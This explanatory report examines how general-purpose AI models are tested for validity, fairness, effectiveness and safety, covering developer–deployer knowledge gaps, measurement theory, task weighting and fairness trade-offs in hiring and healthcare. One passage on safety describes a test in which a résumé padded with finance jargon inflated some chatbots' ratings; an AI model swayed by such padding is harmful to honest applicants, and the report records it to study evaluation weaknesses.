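# Testing general-purpose AI models for validity, fairness, effectiveness and safety across sectors

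## Who builds, who deploys, and what each side knows

A general-purpose AI model is a trained computer model that can attempt many kinds of task, including tasks its developer did not foresee. Familiar examples are the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which answer questions, summarise records, write software, and score or sort text. A few companies train the most capable models, and many other organisations use them. OpenAI counts more than a million businesses using its models (*How Indeed uses AI to help evolve the job search*, 2026).

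A hospital or recruitment firm that adopts a general-purpose AI model needs evidence that the model is fit for the job, and that evidence is initially split between two parties. The developer, which trains the model and makes it available to others, knows few of its uses. The deployer, which uses the model for a particular purpose, understands that use but has little of the developer's knowledge of the model.

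### Model, application and deployment

In ordinary speech, "the AI" can mean a model, an application or a deployment, but testing one does not establish how the others will behave.

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) together with the architecture that fixes how a computer combines them. Under the legal definition quoted alongside the EU AI Act's *Recital 100*, a general-purpose model must also have "significant generality" and be able to serve many different products. A model by itself is of little use to a patient or a pupil. It needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a working system, according to another recital of the Act.

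An application is a working product or internal tool that is built on a model and has its own instructions, data, interface and human users. Sun and colleagues screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that definitions often conflict or blur at the boundary between model and application. A Chinese court had to draw that boundary in a case they describe. It convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material because it found that the components they had added, not the underlying model, had elicited the material.

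A deployment is one organisation's use of an application, with its own staff, rules and affected people. For example, a hospital and a clinic might use the same application to draft replies to patients. At the hospital, a nurse reads every draft before it goes out, while the clinic sends drafts automatically at night. These are two separate deployments, and a mistake that the nurse would catch at the hospital would reach the patient at the clinic.

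Suppose one developer offers a model and three organisations build on it, all using the same parameters. A recruitment firm gives it a job description and résumés, asks it to score each résumé out of 100, and interviews the highest-scoring applicants. A clinic connects it to the inbox where patients send their questions. A school service instructs it to tutor pupils with hints, without giving them the answers.

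Each use has real examples. The job site Indeed works with OpenAI on more than a dozen products, and OpenAI's *AI in the Enterprise* names GPT-4o mini as the model that matched job seekers to jobs there. Anthropic has offered its Claude models to healthcare providers for triaging patients' messages, among other tasks, according to Fortune (2026), and its *Build with Claude* lists two recruitment companies, micro1 and Skillfully, as customers. In education, the non-profit Khan Academy has a tutoring chatbot, Khanmigo, which an early Fortune article described as powered by OpenAI's GPT-4. Khan Academy's *New AI Tools Bring Interactive Diagrams and Targeted Practice* describes features for the 2026 school year that rely on Google's Gemini models. Khanmigo has kept its name and its pupils, but part of the technology behind it has changed, so a test from when it ran on GPT-4 may no longer describe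 the product.

### How a purpose-built system differs

Testing is simpler when a system has one job. The makers of a program that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs know its task before they build it. A biopsy can show whether each photograph is of a melanoma, and the makers can decide in advance how many missed cancers they will tolerate. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out that such programs have been more accurate on lighter skin, because most of the training photographs were of lighter-skinned patients. Researchers could measure this serious fault because they could check the program's answer for each photograph against a correct diagnosis.

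The same holds in hiring. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) describes a study of a platform whose makers built 60 job-specific models for 26 employers. Across about 400,000 candidates, the selection rate for Black candidates was 0.93 of the rate for white candidates, above the four-fifths mark that US regulators use as a warning line. The researchers have ties to the platform, which is a reason for caution, but the figure at least describes a known task. A narrow purpose does not guarantee a good result, however. Amazon's experimental recruiting tool, which learned from ten years of the company's résumés, marked applicants down for the word "women's", and Amazon eventually abandoned it.

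A general-purpose model comes with no such list of tasks and right answers. Raman and colleagues observe that tests for unfairness in a model's output typically assume a clearly defined use. That assumption fails when the uses are many and unforeseen. A patient who asks a clinic's model about a drug dose wants a direct answer, but a model tutoring a pupil fails if it gives one. OpenAI tells its business customers something similar: "Your key metrics will depend on what matters most for each use case."

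### Four questions about one tool

Whatever the use, there are four properties worth testing for, and the recruitment firm's shortlisting tool shows how they differ.

The scores are valid if they reflect how well each applicant fits the job. Specialists distinguish several kinds of validity, but all of them concern whether a number supports the conclusion someone draws from it. Fairness is the absence of unjustified differences in treatment, errors or outcomes between groups or individuals. One of several fairness questions is whether two equally qualified applicants get the same score when one has a name common among Black Americans and the other a name common among white Americans. Testers have to state which question they are testing. The tool is effective if, in ordinary use, the firm hires better people with it than it would without it. It is safe if the likelihood and severity of harm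 from its failures and misuse, such as the rejection of strong applicants or the leak of their personal details, stay within a limit the firm has stated.

A tool can pass a test of one property and fail a test of another. In 2025, Webster tested eight publicly available chatbot services as a hiring manager might use them, asking each to rate fictitious résumés from 1 to 100. Some copies of a résumé differed only in the applicant's name and matching email address; others had the name removed. The fast version of xAI's Grok looked very fair. On two of the three résumés, its average score varied by less than a tenth of a point whatever the name. Named copies of the third, underqualified résumé scored up to five points lower than unnamed ones, but Webster found no detectable bias overall. Webster then submitted all three résumés, without names, for a single human-resources job. Grok gave 92 to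 the applicant with a human-resources career, 92 to one from bank call centres and 89 to one from finance. Whether the résumé matched the role explained none of the variation in Grok's scores, so the tool that had treated names evenly was barely assessing applicants' fit for the job.

ChatGPT's fast version did nearly the opposite. It scored the same three applicants 83, 61 and 24, so it could tell a relevant career from an irrelevant one. Yet on the underqualified résumé, the copies with names averaged three to five points below the copy without. The drop affected all six combinations of race and gender that Webster tried, so it is weak evidence that the tool favoured one group over another, but it does show that something irrelevant to the work changed the score. Newer models have replaced both versions, so the particular numbers matter little now. Equal scores across groups can still mislead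 with any model, because a tool that ignores the résumé will also produce them.

Effectiveness needs its own evidence. In the interview OpenAI published, Indeed's chief revenue officer, Maggie Hulce, said that employers who use the AI features of one recruiting product hire 40% faster. Employers who choose those features may differ from those who do not, so the features may not explain the whole difference. Hiring speed also does not measure how well the people hired do the job or whether the hiring is fair.

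On safety, Webster wrote a résumé for a service worker with no finance experience and filled it with finance terms, including a mention of overhearing conversations about working capital. The jargon strongly affected how some chatbots rated the applicant for a finance director's post. A shortlisting tool could rank honest applicants well and still be open to this kind of misuse.

### What each side can see

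Neither the developer nor the deployer can easily answer any of these questions alone. The table shows what each is in a position to know.

| The developer knows | The deployer knows |
|---|---|
| Training: what data and methods went into the model | Users: who works with the tool, and whom its output affects |
| General test results: scores on exams, coding tasks and safety tests | Workflow: where the output goes, and whether a person checks it |
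| Known weaknesses: kinds of failure seen across many tasks | Stakes: what a wrong answer costs in this setting |
| Aggregate usage: how much people use the model, where and for what | Local outcomes: who got the job, who recovered, who learned |

Aggregate usage belongs in the left column only when the developer runs the model on its own servers. Such developers can track how and why people use their models, according to Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), a review of 13 developers by a non-profit coalition. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download loses much of this information. Even a developer with usage data may see that the model scored a résumé at 83 and never learn how the applicant performed in the job. In the right column, Khan Academy has access to classrooms that OpenAI and Google cannot match. It studies Khanmigo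 by observing classrooms, interviewing teachers and pupils and reading chat transcripts, and between October 2025 and April 2026 it ran a series of product tests to see which changes helped.

Supply chains often involve more than a developer and a deployer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the developer, the company that adapts the model, the firm that uses the result in its business, and the person affected. In the Indeed case, OpenAI trains the model, Indeed builds the recruiting product, and an employer decides whom to hire. The deployer's knowledge is therefore split between Indeed, which knows the product's design, and the employer, which knows how the new recruit performed. The paper adds that the companies in the middle are often smaller and less technically able than the developer, although they customise the model for the settings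 where harm occurs.

### A gap in both directions

*Information Flow* (March 2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), is an early official account of this split. Deployers may lack information they need to use a system well. For example, an employer that relies on AI in hiring might need to know whether the people in the training data resemble its own applicants. Developers may also lack information about how their systems are used. A developer that does not know where its product is used may make inaccurate claims about it, and the maker of an image generator cannot do much about deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people) without learning how others have adapted the tool and what has gone wrong. NTIA noted that the gap "may be particularly large" for foundation models (another name for general-purpose models).

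Commenters told NTIA different things about who should be responsible for AI systems. Some said developers, because they make the critical early decisions and have privileged knowledge. Others said deployers, because a system's actual effects depend on the context in which it is used. In *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), NTIA concluded that both should be accountable, with developers telling deployers about intended uses and deployers reporting modifications and real effects back to developers. NTIA relied on comments and examples, and did not measure the gap between what developers and deployers know.

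*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items of public disclosure. The average was 40, down from 58 the year before. Some of that fall reflects new items and newly included companies, but most of the companies scored in both years also dropped. The 13 companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use the models after release and with what effect. No company adequately reported how far its training data overlapped with the tests it cited, so a deployer cannot tell whether a high score reflects skill or prior exposure to the questions. The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) likewise found that developers of the leading models rarely report results on tests of fairness and other aspects of responsible AI. IBM scored 95 on the transparency index, which suggests that companies choose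 to withhold much of this information.

### What neither side knows

Reed and colleagues give three reasons why risks stay hidden from the firm using a system. Commercial secrecy may conceal them, a company further up the supply chain may have created a risk without realising it, or a risk may lie in how several companies' components interact and so appear only once the system is in use. Disclosure cannot reveal the last two kinds of risk until somebody discovers them.

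Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, illustrate the problem of interacting components with a hypothetical workplace mental health chatbot. An employee types that they are feeling overwhelmed. A database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another company's classifier labels the case a crisis, and a language model replies accordingly. Passing stress leads to a formal report, even if no component malfunctioned. Neumann and Singh write that typically nobody in such a chain can observe all the components and their interactions.

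No one knows how common harm is across all uses, either. Partnership on AI found more public information than ever about how people use these models, but could not tell from it how often serious incidents occur. Some harms would be hard to spot even with one deployer's full records. Raman and colleagues warn that when many organisations rely on the same model, the same flawed pattern of inference can affect a person in one decision after another. If ten employers' shortlisting tools share a model that marks down people who took years out to care for a relative, each employer sees what looks like one weak application among hundreds, and the developer sees the scores but not who was hired. Only the applicant sees all ten rejections, and may not know that AI was involved.

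## What a test score can support

If a model scores 90% on a medical exam, a clinic can conclude that it answered nine in ten of those questions correctly under the conditions of that exam. The clinic needs separate evidence to infer that the model understands medicine or will answer the clinic's patients well. Measurement theory deals with how to justify such inferences. Psychologists and education researchers developed much of it for school exams, aptitude tests and personality questionnaires, and AI researchers have since borrowed it.

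### Qualities that nobody can observe directly

A tester can count the invoices that a model copied correctly, but has to infer reasoning ability, helpfulness or an applicant's fit for a job from something observable. Such abstract qualities are called constructs. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct that its users take it to measure.

The term "construct validity" came from a committee of the American Psychological Association that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what to investigate before publishing a psychological test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, wrote the classic account, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They imagine a test, X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed an exam. The correlation needs no interpretation as a statement about sweating, but the claim that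 X measures proneness to anxiety does, because X might instead measure academic ambition. More evidence can help decide between the two. If X measures anxiety, high scorers should also seem tense to their friends and think less clearly under the stress of electric shocks. If it measures ambition, scores should rise with career aims. Cronbach and Meehl called such a web of expected relationships a nomological network. The strength of a claim about a construct depends on the strength of this network, so construct validity is a matter of degree.

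*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies these ideas to computer systems that score people. It starts with the example of height. Each measurement equals the true height plus an error, and with an ordinary ruler the errors cancel out over many measurements. On dating websites, both men and women exaggerate their height, but men do so more often and by more, so collecting more profiles does not remove the error or the difference in error between the groups.

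A serious example comes from American healthcare, where software selected patients for programmes that offer extra help with complex illness. The programmes were meant for the patients with the greatest need, and many of the models used the cost of care as a stand-in for need. But cost also depends on access to care, and less had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with comparable needs. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected were Black. Someone who checked only how accurately the software predicted costs could have missed this fault.

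A measurement should also be reliable, which means that it gives similar results when the thing measured has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach describe a statistical model of teaching effectiveness that gave Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. But a reliable measurement can still measure the wrong thing. A recruitment tool could give an applicant 83 every time and still be scoring how polished the résumé is.

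Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, distinguish a loose background concept, a precise definition of it, the instrument that measures it, and the resulting measurements. They observe that researchers tend to go straight from the loose concept to the instrument, skipping the definition. A clinic that wants "helpful" replies would have to define "helpful" before it could write a scoring guide. The definition might be that a reply answers the patient's question, agrees with the record and tells the patient when to seek urgent care. Without a definition, two evaluators can both report "helpfulness" but have measured different things.

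### Three separate ways to be wrong

A test can measure the right property and still mislead. The standard account of how this happens comes from research on teaching. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, Campbell and Stanley defined internal validity as whether the treatment made the difference in a given experiment. External validity concerns which other people, settings, treatments and measures the result extends to.

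Many AI tests involve no treatment, so *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) uses "internal validity" more broadly, to mean whether the evidence supports the claimed relationship or interpretation within the setting studied. For example, exam questions that leaked into a model's training data threaten internal validity in this sense.

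Consider a hospital that tries out a tool for drafting discharge summaries. Each kind of validity can fail while the other two hold.

*Construct validity.* The hospital assigns doctors at random to write with or without the tool, on the wards where it plans to use it, and finds that the tool halves writing time. It then claims that the tool improves summaries. The comparison and setting are sound, but the hospital measured speed and made a claim about quality. A fluent draft can still change "possible drug reaction" to "drug allergy". In one study that Mukundan and colleagues cite, summaries by an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, were more concise and coherent than doctors' own, but were less complete and contained more errors. The model would have scored higher than the doctors on a test of readability alone.

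*Internal validity.* This time the hospital uses the right measure, clinically important errors, and counts them on its own wards. But it compares the month before the tool arrived with the month after, and in between it hired pharmacists to check medication lists. Errors fall, and nobody can tell whether the tool or the pharmacists caused the drop.

*External validity.* Suppose the hospital runs a randomised trial in which specialists correct every draft, counts the right errors and finds a real reduction. A small clinic that files the drafts unread cannot expect the same benefit. Even a system with one narrow job can perform worse in a new setting. Mukundan and colleagues point to research on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, where accuracy varied between hospitals and the models could rely on clues specific to each hospital.

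Features that strengthen a test's internal validity may weaken its external validity, and the reverse, as Campbell and Stanley warned. For example, actors reading from a script let a tester hold everything constant except the model, but real patients forget things, change the subject and leave out important symptoms. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) want evaluations of general-purpose models to have both kinds of validity, along with reproducibility and portability. They noted that EU law required such evaluations, but no standards yet existed to ensure these qualities.

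One easy remedy is to state the setting as part of the result. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) borrows this practice from self-driving cars, which engineers evaluate for particular roads, weather and traffic. Any claim beyond those conditions needs more evidence. Similarly, a clinic can test the claim that a model is "safe for drafting replies that a nurse reads" but not the broader claim that it is "safe for healthcare".

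### Matching the claim to the evidence

A test's validity depends on the inference drawn from its scores. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences," and *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) takes this as a starting point. Its framework begins with the claim someone wants to make and works back to the evidence that claim would need. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a short version for policymakers, reduces this to asking what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match.

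The framework separates criteria, which a tester can measure directly, from constructs, which a tester cannot. If a model solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, that is reasonable evidence that it can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, since the two draw on similar techniques. It is much weaker evidence that the model reasons like a human expert in general. The broader claim may well be true, but an olympiad score cannot establish it.

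Salaudeen and colleagues work through the same widening of claims with GPQA, a set of expert-written multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry at graduate level:

- **Claim: the model answers such questions accurately.** The score measures this directly. What remains is to check that the questions cover the subject (content validity) and that the result holds for other questions and formats (external validity).
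- **Claim: the model answers scientific questions in general.** This is also measurable, but it is a different thing from the score. Someone needs to show that GPQA scores predict it, for instance by comparing them with results on real graduate exams. This is criterion validity.
- **Claim: the model has general reasoning ability.** This is a construct. GPQA scores should rise and fall with other tests of reasoning, and testers should be able to tell reasoning apart from memorised knowledge.

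The framework adds consequential validity, meaning the effects of acting on the score, such as when an employer replaces staff with a tool that is good only at multiple choice. Under the framework, claims also need stronger evidence where mistakes do more harm, so a claim about medical triage needs independent replication but one about puzzle games does not.

This approach is useful because a flawed test can still support a modest claim. For example, a clinic could check whether several models' GPQA scores predict the quality of their replies to its own patients, without settling whether GPQA measures reasoning.

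The approach is weaker on constructs, which are hard to avoid when testing general-purpose models. Stanford HAI explains that developers with no particular use in mind test for abstract abilities, such as reasoning, that they assume will help with many tasks. Inferring skill at diagnosis from reasoning ability requires a network of established relationships like the one around anxiety, and Salaudeen and colleagues concede that AI evaluation mostly lacks one. Their framework is therefore more useful for identifying unsupported claims about reasoning than for providing the missing support.

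### Why one score does not travel

Even when every task score is sound, averaging them can mislead. Take a model that succeeds on 95% of drafting tasks, 80% of document lookups and 60% of long advice conversations. The success rate that a deployer should expect is a weighted sum:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s is the model's score on one task, each w is that task's share of the deployer's work, and the shares add up to 1. The table applies the formula to an even mix of tasks, to an office that mainly drafts letters, and to a helpline that mainly gives advice.

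| Task | Model's score | Even mix | Letter-writing office | Advice helpline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 95% | one third | 80% | 10% |
| Document lookup | 80% | one third | 15% | 20% |
| Long advice conversations | 60% | one third | 5% | 70% |
| **Expected success** | | **78%** | **91%** | **67.5%** |

For the office, the sum is 0.80 × 95 + 0.15 × 80 + 0.05 × 60 = 91. For the helpline, it is 0.10 × 95 + 0.20 × 80 + 0.70 × 60 = 67.5. Both use the same model, but its published average of 78% is 13 points too low for the office and 10.5 points too high for the helpline.

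The mix of tasks can also change which model is best. A rival that scored 85%, 80% and 75% on the three tasks would average 80% with equal weights, which would rank it above the original model. Switching to the rival would raise the helpline's success rate from 67.5% to 77%, but would lower the office's from 91% to just under 84%.

In real comparisons, changing the weights in a score has changed which method ranks first. *Right Family, Wrong Skill* (2026) compares methods for finding the right skill for an AI agent to use. One method led when a certain type of query had no weight, but another led when that type had half the weight or more. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) publishes a weighted score in which two sets of mathematics problems make up 70% of the total. It presents the weights as illustrative and reports how the results change under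 others, since another deployment may have different priorities. A clinic, for example, certainly would.

A developer can measure the task scores in the formula once and publish them for everyone, but only the deployer can supply the weights. The deployer can calculate them from its records of what staff and customers ask for or, before launch, estimate them. If the developer publishes only the average, the deployer doesn't have the task scores to which it could apply its own weights.

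The sum works only if the task scores stay the same in the new setting, and they may not. The 80% for document lookup might combine 95% on typed letters with 50% on handwritten forms, in a test with two letters for every form. An office whose files are half handwritten would then get 72.5%. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the mix of cases changes while the relationship between a case and its outcome stays the same. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) warns that average test performance can hide failures when a model does worst on the cases that are most common in use. If the developer reports separate scores for typed and handwritten documents, the deployer can reweight them to match its own files, and the sum works again.

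Reweighting test results cannot correct for what *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) calls concept shift, in which the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes. If a health service revises its dosing rules, the previously correct answer to a dosing question becomes wrong. Reweighting the old results will not reveal this, so the deployer has to test again.

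Test results are especially hard to generalize to long conversations, because what a user types next depends on the model's last reply, the interface and the user's own choices. Mukundan and colleagues argue that a benchmark average cannot guarantee performance in such use unless someone can justify the assumptions that connect the test conversations to future ones. This matters most to the helpline, where advice makes up 70% of the work. If the advice score falls from 60% to 45% with worried callers, the helpline's overall success rate drops to 57%. That rate also counts a clumsy letter and dangerous advice as one failure each, so a deployer has to weigh harm separately.

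### From a forecast to a judgement about a person

Other inferences are about the people a model assesses. Mukundan and colleagues imagine an employer with a model that predicts whether a new employee will stay for a year. The model has predicted this well for past employees. Managers read a low score as a sign of poor diligence, and the employer proposes to reject low scorers automatically.

The proposal contains three claims: that the model forecasts retention, that a low score reveals poor diligence, and that rejecting low scorers will improve recruitment. The model's track record is evidence about the first claim, but it does not establish the other two, however accurate the model is.

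The case against the diligence claim is partly mathematical. Let *o* stand for everything on record, including who left, and *z* for a hidden quality such as diligence. Any theory of how the hidden quality relates to the records can be written as q(z | o), the probability of each level of diligence given a particular record. The full picture is then

p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)

Whichever theory one chooses, summing over all values of *z* gives p(o), the pattern in the records. Suppose 40 of 100 past employees with a certain work history left within the year. One theory is that they lacked diligence, and another is that they were as diligent as anyone but had better offers. Both theories fit the 40 departures perfectly, and 10,000 more records of the same kind would not show which is right. Different evidence might, such as exit interviews or a work sample that the employer has good reason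 to believe measures diligence.

Leaving out a relevant fact can distort the interpretation of a test score. Suppose that university marks rise by 0.3 for each point on an admissions test and by 0.4 for each point of school quality, and that pupils who score one point higher come on average from schools that are 0.5 points better. An analyst who leaves out school quality will find that marks rise by 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5 for each test point. The test may still predict marks well, but a university that interprets a low score as a limited capacity to learn attributes part of the school's effect to the pupil.

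To deal with such gaps, Mukundan and colleagues propose that institutions prepare a validity case, a reasoned account of the evidence for each claim that supports an important decision. The table applies the validity case's questions to the retention model.

| Question | What the employer would have to show |
|---|---|
| What is the claim? | Whether "retention" covers people who resigned, people it dismissed, or both |
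| Do the records measure it? | How past hiring and working conditions shaped who stayed |
| What else could explain the pattern? | Whether pay, supervision or outside offers account for departures |
| Does the evidence apply here? | That a model checked on past employees also works for all applicants |
| How much reliance does it justify? | That using the score improves hiring compared with the alternatives |
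| Who answers a challenge? | A named reviewer who can set the score aside and correct a decision |
| When must reliance change? | Which events, such as a new model or new working conditions, require fresh checks |

The developer would supply evidence of the model's abilities and known limits, and the deployer would justify the local use. An assessor could then require the institution to reword or withdraw a claim that has no defensible meaning, or to gather more evidence or narrow the use. The assessor could also require it to keep within a use that the evidence supports, or to suspend a use that the evidence contradicts and reconsider past decisions. In the hiring example, managers would have to stop saying that low scorers lack diligence, and the employer could not reject applicants automatically until it had evidence about the actual applicants and the effect of the policy.

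Mukundan and colleagues base this duty on dignity, autonomy and privacy, drawing on a 2017 privacy judgment by India's Supreme Court. They acknowledge that the proposal still needs trials to show whether assessors reach consistent conclusions and whether decisions improve, and that extra paperwork would not prove either.

### When the employer only wants a forecast

The employer could drop any claim about diligence and reply that it only wants to know who is likely to stay. Cronbach and Meehl made a similar point when they noted that an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but may care about something that a block test predicts. Salaudeen and colleagues likewise draw on a school of thought in which a test that reliably predicts an outcome can be valid for predicting it, even if nobody agrees on what quality the test measures.

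The reply is right on this narrow point, and Mukundan and colleagues accept it. A forecast does not have to be based on a cause, let alone on a theory of character. For example, a symptom helps a doctor diagnose a disease even though it is an effect of the disease.

But the reply does not justify automatic rejection. The employer knows only whether the people it hired stayed, so it has no outcomes for the kinds of applicant it used to turn away. Accurate forecasts also do not show that acting on them helps. If people leave because one manager treats them badly, rejecting the applicants most likely to leave may shrink the pool of good candidates without fixing the cause. A trial of the hiring policy could settle whether it helps, and would not need a claim about character either.

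A bare forecast may also fail when conditions differ from those in which someone checked it, such as when an employer moves to remote work or opens a warehouse. Cronbach and Meehl made this point about counsellors, who have to predict behaviour in situations where nobody has tried the test and so must rely on a broader understanding of the person. An employer whose conditions have changed can either collect new outcomes or explain why the old pattern should continue. That explanation can involve circumstances rather than character. If long commutes caused most departures, for example, remote work would make the old scores nearly useless.

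Mukundan and colleagues object that when an applicant's chances depend on how other people behaved, the applicant's own conduct and capacity to change can count for too little. Better data would not answer this objection. Taken strictly, it would apply to almost any selection method, since interviewers also judge applicants by their experience of earlier candidates. They do not take it that far and allow forecasts about individuals, but they want the employer to justify the comparison and the applicant to have a real chance to contest it, for example by explaining a career break or demonstrating the work. They also hold interviews and work samples to the same standard, so an employer cannot meet the objection just by replacing the model with an unvalidated interview.

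## Whether one fairness result can cover every use

An employer with good evidence of what its screening scores mean still has to decide what would make them fair. Researchers have proposed several exact and reasonable definitions of fairness, but a screening tool that satisfies one often violates another. This raises the question of whether the developer of a general-purpose model could publish one fairness result that a recruitment firm, a clinic and a school could all rely on.

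### Four definitions of a fair screen

Take a tool that passes or rejects each applicant, and two groups of applicants, A and B. P(pass | A) stands for the share of group A that passes. Three of the definitions compare rates between the groups:

- **Equal selection rates:** P(pass | A) = P(pass | B). The same share of each group passes. Researchers also call this demographic parity.
- **Equal error rates:** P(pass | qualified, A) = P(pass | qualified, B), and the same for the unqualified. An applicant's chance depends on being qualified and not on the group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, named this equalized odds. Their weaker version, equal opportunity, covers only the qualified.
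- **Equal precision:** P(qualified | pass, A) = P(qualified | pass, B). A pass is equally good evidence that someone is qualified, whichever group they belong to.

The fourth definition concerns individuals. Under counterfactual fairness, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) proposed, a decision about someone is fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group:

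P(D with G set to g = d | x, g) = P(D with G set to g′ = d | x, g)

Here D is the decision, d is any possible result, x is what the record shows about the person, g is the person's actual group and g′ is another group. Setting G to g′ also changes whatever depends on group membership. Kusner and colleagues give the example of an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. Suppose people of one race also like red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. The insurer would overcharge them even though it never looks at race. If one of these drivers were of a different race, they might have bought a blue car and paid less.

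To apply this definition, someone has to work out how group membership shaped the record. Webster's test is simpler because it swaps the name on a résumé and leaves the schools, job titles and career gaps unchanged. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) uses an older definition, which requires that similar people have similar chances. The difference between two people's chances of passing must not exceed the distance between them on some measure of what matters for the task. Someone has to choose that measure, and one that suits accountancy will not suit nursing.

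Under US discrimination law, disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral rule disproportionately disadvantages one group, even if nobody intended it. The four-fifths rule of thumb is a quick check for disparate impact, in which one group's selection rate is divided by that of the group with the highest rate. A ratio below 0.8 is a warning that calls for an explanation but does not prove discrimination, and a tool with a higher ratio may still treat individuals unfairly.

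### One screen, three verdicts

Suppose that 100 people from each group apply for a job, and that 60 in group A and 40 in group B are qualified. The screen passes 80% of the qualified and 10% of the unqualified in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants who pass | 48 of 60 | 32 of 40 |
| Unqualified applicants who pass | 4 of 40 | 6 of 60 |
| Selection rate | 52% | 38% |
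| Precision | 48 of 52, or 92% | 32 of 38, or 84% |

The error rates are equal, but the ratio of the selection rates is 38/52, or 0.73, which is below the four-fifths mark. Precision also differs, so a manager who trusts every pass equally will be wrong more often about group B.

Raising the ratio of selection rates would make other measures worse. To reach the four-fifths mark, the firm would have to pass 42 people from group B. If it lowered the bar for that group and passed two more qualified and two more unqualified people, the error rates would no longer match, and precision for group B would fall to 81%. A more accurate screen would not raise the ratio either. A perfect one would pass 60 people from group A and 40 from group B, a ratio of 0.67. Hardt and colleagues object to requiring equal selection rates partly because the requirement can rule out a tool that makes no mistakes. They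 add that a firm could meet it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages matched.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the conflict is a matter of arithmetic. With p for the share of a group that is qualified, the rates are tied together:

share of unqualified who pass = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × share of qualified who pass

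If two groups have the same precision but different values of p, the other two rates cannot both match. In the example, matching group A's 92% precision while still passing 80% of group B's qualified applicants would mean passing only 4.4% of group B's unqualified applicants instead of 10%. Group B's selection rate would then drop to about 35%, further from group A's.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result for tools that give each person a probability. They ask that scores be calibrated in each group, so that 70% of the people who score 0.7 really are qualified. They also ask that qualified people have the same average score in both groups, and that unqualified people do too. Call these averages y and x. Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to its number of qualified people, so

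p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, which gives x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p)

For group A, p/(1 − p) is 1.5, and for group B it is 0.67. The same x and y can fit both equations only if y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction. Otherwise, all three conditions can hold only if both groups have the same share of qualified people. Even a tool that only nearly meets all three conditions must be close to one of these two cases. The theorem also applies to scores that people assign without software.

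Both papers responded to a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, the tool's maker, replied that a high-risk rating was equally precise for both groups. Both sides could be right because reoffending rates differed: in the data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had reoffended. With those rates, a tool that is equally precise for both groups must have different error rates for each.

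The theorems assume that the recorded outcomes are correct, but they may not be. Kusner and colleagues point out that arrest records partly reflect where police patrol. In hiring, "qualified" might mean a good rating from a biased manager, in which case equal error rates would reproduce the manager's bias. Kusner and colleagues suggest basing predictions on factors that group membership does not influence, which would avoid the conflict. That requires a causal account of how the data arose, and people who disagree about that account will disagree about whether the predictions are fair.

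### The argument that no general model can be fair

A deployer with one task can at least choose a definition of fairness and defend it. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that guaranteeing fairness is intractable for the developer of a general-purpose language model, even under a single serious definition. Their argument has three main premises that bear on deployers.

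A language model cannot be unaware of sensitive characteristics. A lender can delete the gender column from a spreadsheet, but a language model learns from vast amounts of ordinary text, which is full of information about gender, age, religion and origin. Removing that information can also remove meaning. Anthis and colleagues imagine a story in which Alice finds a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal. If Portugal is deleted, the reader loses the hint that she went to Brazil, where people speak Portuguese. Deleting explicit mentions would not be enough either, because language models can guess people's age, location and gender from their Reddit posts. Outsiders also cannot check what a model has learned from, because developers disclose so little about their training data.

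This premise is sound, but the argument depends little on it, because a tool can ignore race and still be unfair, as the red car example shows.

The premise about context matters more. Rates such as P(pass | A) describe a particular population, and a general-purpose model has no particular population. Anthis and colleagues cite a proof that no nontrivial model can be fair across every population it might be used on. In the hiring example, suppose a second employer uses the same screen, but half the applicants in each of its groups are qualified. The screen passes 45 people from each group, with a precision of 89% in both, so it meets all three group definitions there, although it fails two of them at the first employer.

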